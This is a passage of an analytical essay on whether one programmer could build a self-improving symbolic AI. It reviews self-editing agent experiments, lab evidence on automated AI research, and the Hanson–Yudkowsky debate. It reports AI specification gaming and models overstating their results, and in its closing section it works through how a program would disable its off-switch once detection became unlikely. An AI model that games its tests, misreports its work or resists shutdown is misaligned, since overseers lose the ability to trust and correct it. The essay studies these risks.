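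Much of the argument for an intelligence explosion is an assumption about these numbers. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy summarises, showed that slightly better successors lead to superintelligence after enough generations if increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. With generations of equal length, this corresponds to r = 1. Chalmers also acknowledged that his argument could fail because the abilities people care about may not improve along with the ability to design software. For example, a tuner could become very good at tuning without getting better at anything else.

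At first, much of the optimisation power comes from the lone programmer, who does not think faster when the program runs faster. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself contributes most of the improvement. Growth before the crossover is poor evidence about r. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller fleets, so by his estimate EURISKO had not reached the crossover in that work.

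Nobody seems to have measured r for a symbolic system, and it would be hard to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that AI capability has no agreed measure on a single scale, and r depends on the scale. If I grows exponentially, r is 1, but the logarithm of I grows linearly, so a researcher who measured capability by that logarithm would get an r of 0 for the same program.

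A usable measurement would also need several doublings on unchanged hardware, with a constant and known amount of human help. Even the tuner poses a problem, because r concerns how good it is at finding further speed-ups, and timing its programs only shows how fast they already run.

### What slows the gains

The most familiar limit is that programs find the easy improvements first. Yampolskiy expects ordinary self-improvement to start with large gains, followed by rarer and smaller ones. His definition of a truly recursive system includes escaping this pattern, but the definition is not evidence that anyone can build one.

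*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and classes some of the improvements as deeper than others. It counts among the deeper ones Muon, a new training method that came out of original research by people and cut the training time by 21%. In a separate task, an AI method sped up a piece of code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task thought the method's strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Better execution helps, but it uses up a known idea, and a person or program then has to supply the next one. This happens to the tuner once it has applied every rule on its list.

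Yampolskiy suggests that a system able to analyse itself completely at the start may lose that ability as it improves, because its complexity can grow faster than its understanding. Bugs make this worse, since one that does no immediate harm is hard to detect and can pass from version to version, with other bugs building on it. In the tuner, the most dangerous place for a bug would be the code that compares old and new outputs, because a fault there would let later faults through.

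Once a program plays checkers perfectly, it cannot improve at checkers. Similarly, a tuner that passes every test in its collection gets no more guidance from those tests. Yampolskiy adds that a system aiming at general intelligence would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do. This is less of a problem for code, because a person can time a sorting routine that is faster than any they could have written.

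A program may also learn to exploit the test, as EURISKO's H59 did. Recent AI models still do this. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which AI models had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. As the title indicates ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best both at the task and at gaming its specification.

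In a July 2026 survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's resistance to exploitation usually limits what a self-improving agent can achieve. They recommend keeping the evaluator out of the agent's control and allowing only changes that make it stricter, such as extra tests. This is sound advice for a lone programmer too, but someone then has to keep writing harder tests, and the system can improve no faster than that person writes them.

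A cleverer program does not necessarily run its experiments faster. Suppose one round of improvement takes ten hours, nine to work out a change and one to test it. If the program becomes a thousand times faster at working out changes, the round still takes just over an hour. To shorten the round further, it needs quicker tests or more hardware. Yampolskiy cites a suggestion by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware and software than to improve itself directly, because it could not compete with specialists such as Intel.

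Theoretical limits exist but are mostly distant. Physics restricts how much computing a given amount of matter can do, but present machines are far below that limit. Some problems have no algorithmic solution, and others probably have no fast exact one, so extra intelligence would bring only better approximations. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether a program has a property such as being very intelligent, but the tuner doesn't need one, since it only has to compare two versions of a particular program on particular inputs.

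Two arguments in Yampolskiy's review seem to count more directly against recursive improvement. Matt Mahoney's argument concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If a program improves itself without any outside information, its original code and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth version. Writing down n takes only about log n digits, so later versions can contain very little information that the original didn't. This is correct, but a program can gain skill without gaining much information in this sense. AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go far better than any person by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. The argument also doesn't apply to a program that runs experiments on the outside world, because such a program takes in new information.

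The other argument is supposed to show that intentional self-improvement is impossible. It holds that if a program can turn itself into one that solves a harder problem, the modification was part of solving that problem, so the original program could already solve it. But by this reasoning, a program that needs a century and one that needs a minute are equally capable, and that difference in speed is most of what matters in the lone-programmer scenario.

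### Agents that edit their own code

The most informative recent experiments combine program code with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Ren and colleagues call the code around the model the scaffold, which includes the model's instructions, its memory, its tools and the logic that decides what happens next. People write the scaffold by hand in readable code, so it is the part of a modern system most like the lone programmer's work.

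*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. It was named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but did not have to prove that a change was an improvement before making it. The agent could read and rewrite any of its own running code, including the part that did the rewriting, and check its score on practice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the changes, and the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the questions. On mathematics problems in several languages, plain step-by-step prompting scored 28%, while the best agent after up to 30 rounds of changes scored 64%. A full run cost about $15.

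In 100 trials, 92 had a temporary drop in performance, 4 ended unexpectedly, and 14 finished worse than they had started. When the researchers lifted the restrictions, the score rose to 91%, mainly because the agent began calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. The improvement was real but relied on another system's ability, which makes it similar to renting a supercomputer, a case that Yampolskiy's definition excludes.

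A result especially relevant to symbolic AI came from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its use of the language model, the agent abandoned that method and wrote a program that searched through the possible combinations, which solved every puzzle. The finished solver was purely symbolic, but the agent relied on a trained network to come up with it. In other runs, where the agent kept a language-model method that had started out weak, it never beat a technique that people had already published.

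Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, came closer to testing whether the gains compound. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
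3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The underlying language models never changed. After 80 rounds, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, agents tested with OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

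Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the editor never improved. That version reached 39% on SWE-bench, which means a fixed editor could account for 19 of the 30 points the full system gained. The other 11 points are the best evidence in any of these experiments that improvements can help produce further improvements. Agents in the full system were also more likely to produce working descendants (51% against 33%).

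Even so, the 11 points may overstate the effect. The full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor, so the extra computing may explain some of the difference. The researchers measured variation between runs only on Polyglot. The best agent scored 50%, close to the 51% that the leading open-source agent designed by people scored on the same tasks. Many of the system's discoveries were sensible practices, such as viewing only part of a file, or making several attempts and picking the best. The system may have been catching up with what good engineers already knew, though on Polyglot it overtook Aider, an agent that people had developed for over a year.

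The improvements also carried over unevenly to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original agent 19%. On Polyglot, switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the evolved agent with almost no advantage over the original, 36.8% against 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues read both results as signs of general improvement, but the Polyglot figures are weak support for that.

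A later system made similarly useful but bounded gains. *Epi* (2026) describes a research agent that improves its methods using memory, branching and independent review. On 30 optimisation tasks, a version of it scored 5.4% higher than OpenAI's coding agent Codex while using the same model and spending 64% as much on the model. Ren and colleagues warn that self-improvement naturally produces plateaus and setbacks. They want researchers to publish the whole course of a run under a fixed budget instead of its highest score, which would also provide the data needed to estimate r.

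Some of this carries over to hand-written symbolic code, most clearly the archive. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the score on SWE-bench reached just 23%, and when they always built on the best agent so far, it reached about 40%. Some of the final agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. The tuner's programmer could keep an archive in the same way, and it would take up little more than disk space.

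In the experiments with language models, good changes come from the model, which no lone programmer could have written by hand. It was trained on an enormous amount of code and can suggest, for example, that an editing tool should handle single lines. EURISKO had no comparable source of changes, and good candidates became rare.

### Evidence from large laboratories

Large laboratories want AI systems that can do AI research, which would be self-improvement on a much larger scale. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best result,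 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated their findings.

This is a single invention, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the models do in general. But it is the right kind of test for premise 3, because a process that has used up its easy gains needs new methods. It also suggests that a lone programmer who relies on the program's own reports could believe the gains are still compounding after they have stopped.

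Measurements of overall progress look very different. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, cites estimates by the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete with 50% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. From 2022 to 2025 it grew eight- to tenfold each year, which in the growth model looks like r = 1 with a very large k. But spending, hardware and the number of researchers were also growing, so these figures cannot show how much of the growth the AI systems caused. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting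 harder to measure.

A clear acceleration in such measurements would not by itself prove that r is above 1, because a one-off jump in k from a good new idea or a surge in spending would also produce one. Only later measurements could distinguish the two, by showing whether the pace kept rising or stayed at its new level. Even if AI assistance caused the whole acceleration, the result would be about organisations that train networks with vast computing resources, and a programmer cannot improve a symbolic program by the same means.

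### Where sceptics and believers disagree

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI has achieved a great deal in mathematics and that the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve its own ability to make changes. He denies that such systems come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He argues that they improve towards objectives people have set, whereas the great advances in science created new concepts. He asks what the gradient would be "from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity". He also compares the problem to making a living cell from simple chemicals, where chemists can produce many of the parts but nobody has got them to sustain one another.

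Other sceptics object to the evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, while much of AI research is open-ended. In its two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

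Believers reply that improvements can compound without a genius-level breakthrough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic acknowledged that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but thought this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In the article's main example, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training from a fairly vague instruction.

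Klainerman's argument better supports a limit on how far self-improvement can go than the claim that it cannot speed up. A system confined to known concepts could still keep making compounding improvements for a long time if those concepts leave a lot of room for better engineering, as they seem to in large neural networks. But the believers' evidence comes entirely from such networks. The sceptical case is stronger for a symbolic program, because the programmer has to supply its concepts by hand, and both of Lenat's programs ran short of useful things to do with the concepts they had.

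The lone programmer could at least test easily whether the tuner's gains compound, by giving two copies of it the same computing budget and the same unseen programs to speed up. The original tuner would make every change to the first copy's rules, while the newest version would make each change to the second's. If the second copy's lead kept growing over many rounds, the gains would be compounding. If the lead levelled off, the programmer would just have a somewhat better tuner.

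## Whether one person could get there first

Even if a symbolic program's gains could compound, the scenario also depends on premise 4, that one person could write the program before a large organisation produced anything as capable. The case for this premise is that general intelligence may rest on a few insights, which one person could have, and may need so little computing power that a large budget gives little advantage. Its parts may also be so tightly connected that one person would design them better than a committee.

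These claims help the lone programmer mostly in combination. Someone who has the right insight but cannot afford to run the resulting program has to take it to a company. And one person cannot write a program that takes a thousand people to write, even if it would run on a laptop.

### One architect or several

In 2005 Michael Wilson, a software engineer in Britain, wrote on a mailing list that he would not be surprised if the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) came from "one mad genius". Justin Corwin quoted him to a wider audience in *Fwd* (2005) and disagreed.

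Wilson thought that AGI "just doesn't modularise well" and was also extremely difficult to explain. In most software, each programmer needs to know only what the other parts take in and give out. Someone writing the tuner's timing code, for example, can ignore how its rewrite rules work. When Wilson tried designing an AGI with other people, he found that collaboration didn't work for anything nontrivial. If everyone has to understand everything, large teams suffer most, because each pair of designers has to reconcile their views. Two designers make one pair, ten make 45, and fifty make 1,225.

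He did allow his architect a team to follow instructions and build the supporting systems, which is more help than the lone programmer has in this scenario.

Corwin thought the lone inventor was an appealing idea with no evidence behind it. He could not name anyone who had come up with both the theory and the complex final design for a nontrivial part of the modern world. Google's founders did not design its computer clusters, its file system, or MapReduce, the software that divided large computations among those computers, even though the company seemed like a simple idea by two graduate students. These systems shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned.

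He accepted that AI was more integrated than most software, and did not want a corporate division working on it. But he expected several people to work on the core, because one person would be "too prone to conceptual mistakes and self induced theory blocks". People also lose interest, or run out of ideas on problems they are intelligent enough to solve.

EURISKO is a closer comparison than Google, because a seed AI doesn't have to answer queries from millions of people. Lenat wrote EURISKO alone, using a Lisp system that others had built. But EURISKO also illustrates Corwin's worry about getting stuck. It ran short of good candidates, and Lenat responded by starting Cyc, which was far too big for one person.

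*Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence*, posted online by Starglider, apparently a pseudonym of Wilson's, is much less encouraging about amateurs. Starglider gave people who work on general AI as a hobby for a few hours a week "basically zero chance" of doing anything useful. He thought that even a competent, highly intelligent programmer with a good grounding in computer science would need two to four years of intensive study before having a real chance of progress, and that most projects failed completely. He advised readers to join a team if they could and work independently if they couldn't. He ran a small start-up, and wanted more money and good staff before attempting general AI.

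None of this rules out a full-time expert working alone. When a reader asked how many people it would take to build an AGI, Starglider answered that "it might just take one person", though he placed realistic projects somewhere between that and a Manhattan Project. He thought that existing hardware was almost certainly adequate and that a researcher needed only a PC and a good computer science library.

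He also warned that "most symbolic systems don't really generalise", and told readers to distrust new programming languages presented as AGI and any algorithm presented without a realistic example of it doing something useful. He was just as dismissive of neural networks, which all the leading systems are now based on. His technical forecasts therefore deserve less weight than his account of what happens to amateurs.

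### A few insights or thousands

If AGI needs thousands of separate ideas, one person's ability to hold a design together hardly matters. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a test of whether progress in AI depends on a few big ideas or many small ones, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and disputed in *Re*. Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is very far from true, he concluded, progress must depend on many small insights that take years to pick up.

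The test works for insights people have already had, but it cannot show how many are still missing or how large they are. Yudkowsky replied with a biological analogy, citing research by the scientist Orr against the theory that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations, but the analogy is weak evidence about programming.

The two men argued at much greater length in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can produce things so cheaply that it could dominate most industries.

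Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to this in real life. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing much. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference to the team, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

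Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case was different because the tools left the brains of the people designing them unchanged, whereas a self-improving AI would change the system doing the designing. This difference only matters once the program does most of the design work. Until then, a lone programmer is in Engelbart's position, but without a team.

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky estimated that AGI needed about ten more insights, each roughly as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and thought it was probably less than a hundred. His main evidence was the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. He took at least 90% of that to be junk, which would leave 75 megabytes or less for the design of the whole body, including the brain.

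This settles little for one person, as a rough calculation shows. A programmer who writes 10,000 lines a year, at 40 characters a line, produces 0.4 megabytes a year. At that rate, 75 megabytes would take almost 190 years. If the brain's share of the genome is only about one megabyte, a figure raised in later discussion, the work would take two and a half years. Neither estimate includes the time needed to work out what to write, and evolution took billions of years to produce the brain.

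Hanson thought the more important question was how much of a mind's power comes from its architecture, or basic design, and how much from its content, or everything it has accumulated. He compared a mind to New York, which has many design faults but couldn't be surpassed just by laying out better streets in a desert, because its strength lies in the people and businesses already there. He cited Lenat as an expert who agreed. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that a well-designed AI could get its content from a few programmers teaching it at first, and later from the enormous amount of material online.

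Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a project's improvements would spread to its rivals. Hanson expected information to leak and competitors to copy it. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI projects of the time hardly ever used each other's learned knowledge because their architectures were too different, so an AI's improvements to itself would probably stay within its own project. This incompatibility would protect an unusual symbolic program from imitators, but it would also stop its author from using most of what everyone else learns, which is a serious loss for someone with no colleagues.

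Hanson most doubted the size of the final jump. He estimated that an unimportant program would have to become more than twenty orders of magnitude more capable in about a week to be able to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still considered it quite unlikely that one team could find an architectural innovation powerful enough for such a jump within weeks. He did not rule it out, and he was happy for people to work on the possibility.

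This objection applies more to a takeover than to premise 4. For premise 4, the program has to surpass its author before anyone else's program does the same, which it could do without becoming stronger than the whole world. Yudkowsky also pictured a small team rather than a lone programmer. The team takes published work, adds some new insights of its own, and builds the AI in a basement. One person could follow the same route, and would need only the last insight if others had already published the rest.

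Later events have weakened the case for the lone symbolic programmer. Hanson had been sympathetic to Cyc as a way of giving a machine content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right to think Cyc unpromising, and notes that the most advanced AI systems don't need its knowledge. But a reader commenting on it observes that computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky's models had suggested. Writing the content by hand worked badly. Trained networks did get their content from online text, as he expected, but this took huge amounts of computing, which no individual could afford.

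### A gaming chip and thirty person-years

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, has written the most detailed recent defence of a small project. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which today's large language models lack, and that their builders compensate with huge amounts of computing and engineering. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about a hundred million repeating units. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, and nobody yet knows how it works.

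Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to use an algorithm like the brain's, which starts out knowing nothing and learns from experience. This is quite different from symbolic AI, so his view supports the claim that a small group could get there first, but not premise 1.

He guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics chip. He estimates that this would take a thousandth or less of the computing developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, his reference point, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of the data-centre chips he expects researchers to use, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 23 days at full capacity, or about two months at 40% efficiency. A commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000, so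 one training run would cost about $13,000. That is less than the $22,000 that Zhang and colleagues spent on a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and many individuals could afford it.

Byrnes also expects it to take little research, and suggests 0 to 30 person-years, to get from an AI of this kind that first does something impressive to one far more capable than any human. He expects this step to take two years at most, and possibly to happen within a single training run. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, implies millions of person-years of research for the same step.

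If the remaining work after the first impressive version is between 0 and 30 person-years, someone working alone could be practically finished at that point or could need another thirty years. A team of thirty might do the same thirty person-years of work in one year. The estimate also leaves out everything before the first impressive version, which Byrnes thinks is most of the work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the main objection in the comments, arguing that someone with a large cluster of chips would get there before a lone programmer. He expects weaker, less efficient versions of any new approach to come first and to be useful before the approach is complete. Developers would combine them with language models and run them on large clusters. He wrote that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much bigger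 cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

He also disputed that a simple core implies quick progress. He argued that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that developing it took many years of research. Byrnes takes AlphaZero as his model, but Greenblatt estimated that even in Go, moving from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing.

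Another commenter argued that because natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain probably contains many separately useful innovations. If there are twenty, say, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI, and need a long time to find the rest. Someone else replied that copying a finished design is different from evolving one, since an engineer who rebuilds a modern steam engine piece by piece may not get it to run until the last piece is in place.

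In his partial reply to these objections, Byrnes accepted that early versions would work less well. But he doubted that the new approach would do anything language models couldn't already do until it was nearly complete, so nobody would have much reason to fund the early versions. He also thought that mixing in imitation of human text would hinder the approach, since a person who hears something she doesn't understand learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it. In July 2026 he added that language models improve through a long series of small steps because they rely on data and computing power, so brain-like AI would not follow the same pattern.

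Greenblatt has the stronger argument on one point. Even if incomplete versions impress nobody, people with large clusters can try an idea before it is efficient enough to run on one chip. A lone inventor could stay ahead of them only if the early versions worked badly however much computing they got, or if the inventor kept the idea secret. Byrnes may be right that the first condition holds for brain-like algorithms, but nobody has one to test. EURISKO is evidence against it for symbolic AI, because it was useful in some domains though it was far from general, and a better-funded group could have developed it further.

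### Why a richer group would not have done it already

More simply, a sceptic can object that if one person could build such a program, a well-funded group with more people and machines should have built it sooner. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge potential profits rarely arrive suddenly, years after they became possible, but he lists a few late inventions. Travellers carried suitcases for a long time before anyone put wheels on them. The baseball "torpedo bat", with its thickest part moved closer to the hands, became famous only in 2025. He also cites Pearl's framework for causality, a simple and elegant answer to decades of confusion.

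Bitcoin is the closest example to the lone-programmer scenario. Its inventor, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, was one person or a small group, and combined cryptographic techniques that had existed for years. No bank or software company did it first, but few of them were looking for a currency without a central issuer. Inventions that arrive long after they became possible are most common where few people are looking, whereas companies have spent enormous sums searching for more capable AI.

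The sceptic's argument is stronger against any particular programmer than against the possibility that some lone programmer succeeds. Suppose ten large groups each test 200 serious ideas a year, while 1,000 capable people working alone each test one. The people working alone then run a third of the tests. If every idea is equally likely to be the right one, there is a one-in-three chance that one of these people will be first, but each individual's chance is only one in 3,000. Cheap computing lets more people take part. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups or individuals could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

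The calculation's weak point is its assumption that all ideas are equally good. If Starglider is right that most amateurs' ideas are worth very little, the effective number of lone competitors is much smaller than 1,000. University researchers and small companies also do much of the work outside the largest laboratories, and a success by one of them would not confirm premise 4, which is about a single person.

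Having the idea first may not be enough, either. Suppose an insight would take one person two more years to develop, but a team of twenty only three months. A lone inventor who publishes it immediately will probably lose. To win, the inventor has to keep it secret, and the large groups have to go 21 months without finding it themselves. Academic habits make secrecy harder, because a researcher who delays publishing may get no credit.

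The best reply for a symbolic programmer is that the large companies have spent most of their money on trained networks, so a good symbolic idea could go unused for years even if everyone at those companies is competent. This makes the lack of a symbolic AGI weaker evidence that one is impossible. But the companies' neglect only removes competition from people using the same method. The programmer also has to finish before a trained network reaches AGI, and those networks are already far ahead. Several decades of serious work on symbolic AI also produced disappointing results, which gives companies a reason to neglect it.

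### One person with a team of coding agents

Since 2005, the lone architect has gained something close to the team of implementers that Wilson allowed for, because one person can now direct many AI coding agents. METR estimates that, as of May 2026, AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.

If the programmer works eight hours a day and spends an hour checking each of these tasks, they can check eight a day. Four will be good, and those four would have taken a skilled person 48 hours. The programmer is then doing the work of six people and would finish thirty person-years of work in five years. This assumes that an hour is enough to catch every failure and that the work divides into 12-hour tasks, though Wilson said AGI does not divide that way.

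Agents could help most with the work that limited EURISKO. Lenat had to prepare each of its eight domains by hand. A programmer today could ask agents to prepare hundreds of domains and to write test programs and rewrite rules for the tuner. The resulting code would still be symbolic, and people could read it. The Gödel Agent's solver for the Game of 24 was a small example of such code.

This partly answers Hanson's point about content, because a language model contains much of what people know and can write some of it down as rules. It does not solve the problem of relevance, because a program with ten million rules still has to find the few that matter in a given situation. The problem may get worse as agents add more rules. If the programmer has the finished program use a language model to find the relevant rules, the result is no longer a symbolic AI in the sense of this scenario.

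Agents are less useful against the mistakes Corwin worried about. A programmer can ask one to criticise a design, which is better than having no colleagues. But agents can handle all the engineering and still produce research that experts reject, as in the AI as Normal Technology case studies. A lone programmer with a mistaken theory might get a large, well-tested program built on it.

The help also makes the programmer dependent on other people in a way the original scenario did not. Most of the strongest models run on their developers' computers. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse a request, and its staff may be able to see what a customer is building. That kind of monitoring differs from tracking who owns large amounts of computing power. The programmer can avoid some of this by downloading a publicly released model and running it privately, but still depends on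 someone having paid to train it.

How much this matters depends on when the programmer uses the model. If agents help write a symbolic program that then runs and improves itself without them, the finished program is independent. If the program needs a foundation model to suggest each improvement, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, its progress depends on a system that the programmer neither wrote nor controls.

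Coding agents make it easier for one person to build an ambitious program, but they improve that person's chances of being first much less, because the companies that sell access to the agents can use them earlier and run far more of them. Byrnes doubted that language models would discover the next kind of AI by themselves, and classed them with other useful research tools. If he is right, a person with an unusual idea still has a chance of being first; otherwise, the discovery will probably go to whoever can run the most agents.

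## When the software acts on its own

If one person did finish such a program first, much would depend on what it could do without human approval. In the autonomous case, it chooses and carries out one action after another without waiting for anyone to approve them. It is still autonomous even if its author is watching and can stop it.

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets and tries to achieve its own goals, which may be subgoals of a goal that a person provided. The tuner could therefore be autonomous even though its author wrote its goal. For instance, it might set itself the subgoal of getting access to a second computer.

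A backup job that runs at two every morning also acts without approval, but it is merely automated, because its author chose the action in advance. There is no sharp line between automation and autonomy, and a program can be autonomous only at some hours and for some kinds of action. EURISKO chose its own tasks overnight, between Lenat's reviews. Lenat wrote that even when someone was at the keyboard, the user "can request but never demand". A request went onto the agenda with a very high priority, but another task could still outrank it. EURISKO dealt with interruptions promptly only because it had rules of courtesy, which were heuristics like any others.

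Autonomy in this sense does not require consciousness. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) writes about an AI's fears and beliefs but says readers can take these words as metaphors. His arguments depend only on the system acting as if it had fears and beliefs. Here, a program has a reason to do something if its method of choosing rates that action highly.

The danger also doesn't require malice. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) concludes that "mere indifference" to human values could be enough to make a very powerful system a threat to human survival.

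### The argument for danger

The usual argument that an autonomous program would be dangerous has four steps:

- The program pursues a goal that its author wrote.
- The written goal differs from what the author meant.
- Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, continued operation and greater ability, so the program pursues these too.
- Past some level of ability, the author can no longer correct it.

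EURISKO does not fit the first step very well, since it had many heuristics but no single goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a powerful enough self-improving system would make such a mixture consistent. A system that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. If it examined its own code, it would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. In the limit, it would behave as if maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Omohundro applied this argument to symbolic systems, such as theorem provers and production systems (programs made of if-then rules), as much as to neural networks.

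Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who exploits them, and that making them coherent takes effort. A program could therefore remain a jumble of partly conflicting rules for a long time. It would be harder to predict than a maximiser, though not necessarily safer.

There is better evidence for the second step. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Lenat's account of mornings when he found EURISKO "dead". During the night, it had changed its rules for judging its own work, so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. It could then score well by doing nothing until morning. Salib describes game-playing AIs that lost points whenever they were "killed" and learned to crash the game just before losing.

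These failures were harmless, and a badly written goal may often produce nothing worse than an idle program. In Bengio's much more serious hypothetical example, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. Getting from an idle program to an outcome like that requires the argument's third step.

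### Resources, survival and ability

Omohundro illustrated the third step with a chess robot whose programmer never mentioned survival or computers. A robot that is switched off can't win games, so a plan that keeps it running gets a higher score. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other machines.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a program would not acquire kinder goals just by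 becoming more intelligent.

The tuner example shows how the reasoning works and where it fails. Suppose the tuner rates plans by how many hours of computing they will save over the next 1,000 days, and it can save 100 hours a day. It estimates a 20% chance that its author will soon switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to save 0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000 hours. Disabling the switch would take effort that could have saved 1,000 hours, but the tuner could then expect to save 99,000 hours, so it disables the switch.

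The result reverses if the goal covers fewer than 50 days, because disabling the switch then loses more hours than it gains. It also reverses if the author is likely enough to catch the attempt and turn the tuner off at once. With a 30% chance of this, disabling the switch is worth only 0.7 × 100,000 − 1,000 = 69,000 hours, so the tuner leaves it alone. The break-even chance is 19%.

Suppose the tuner then improves until the chance of being caught falls to 10%. Disabling the switch is now worth 89,000 hours, so the tuner disables it, though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom makes this point about an AI that calculates digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and turn against them once it didn't. A year of good behaviour from a weak program is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger version will behave, even if the weak program never concealed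 anything.

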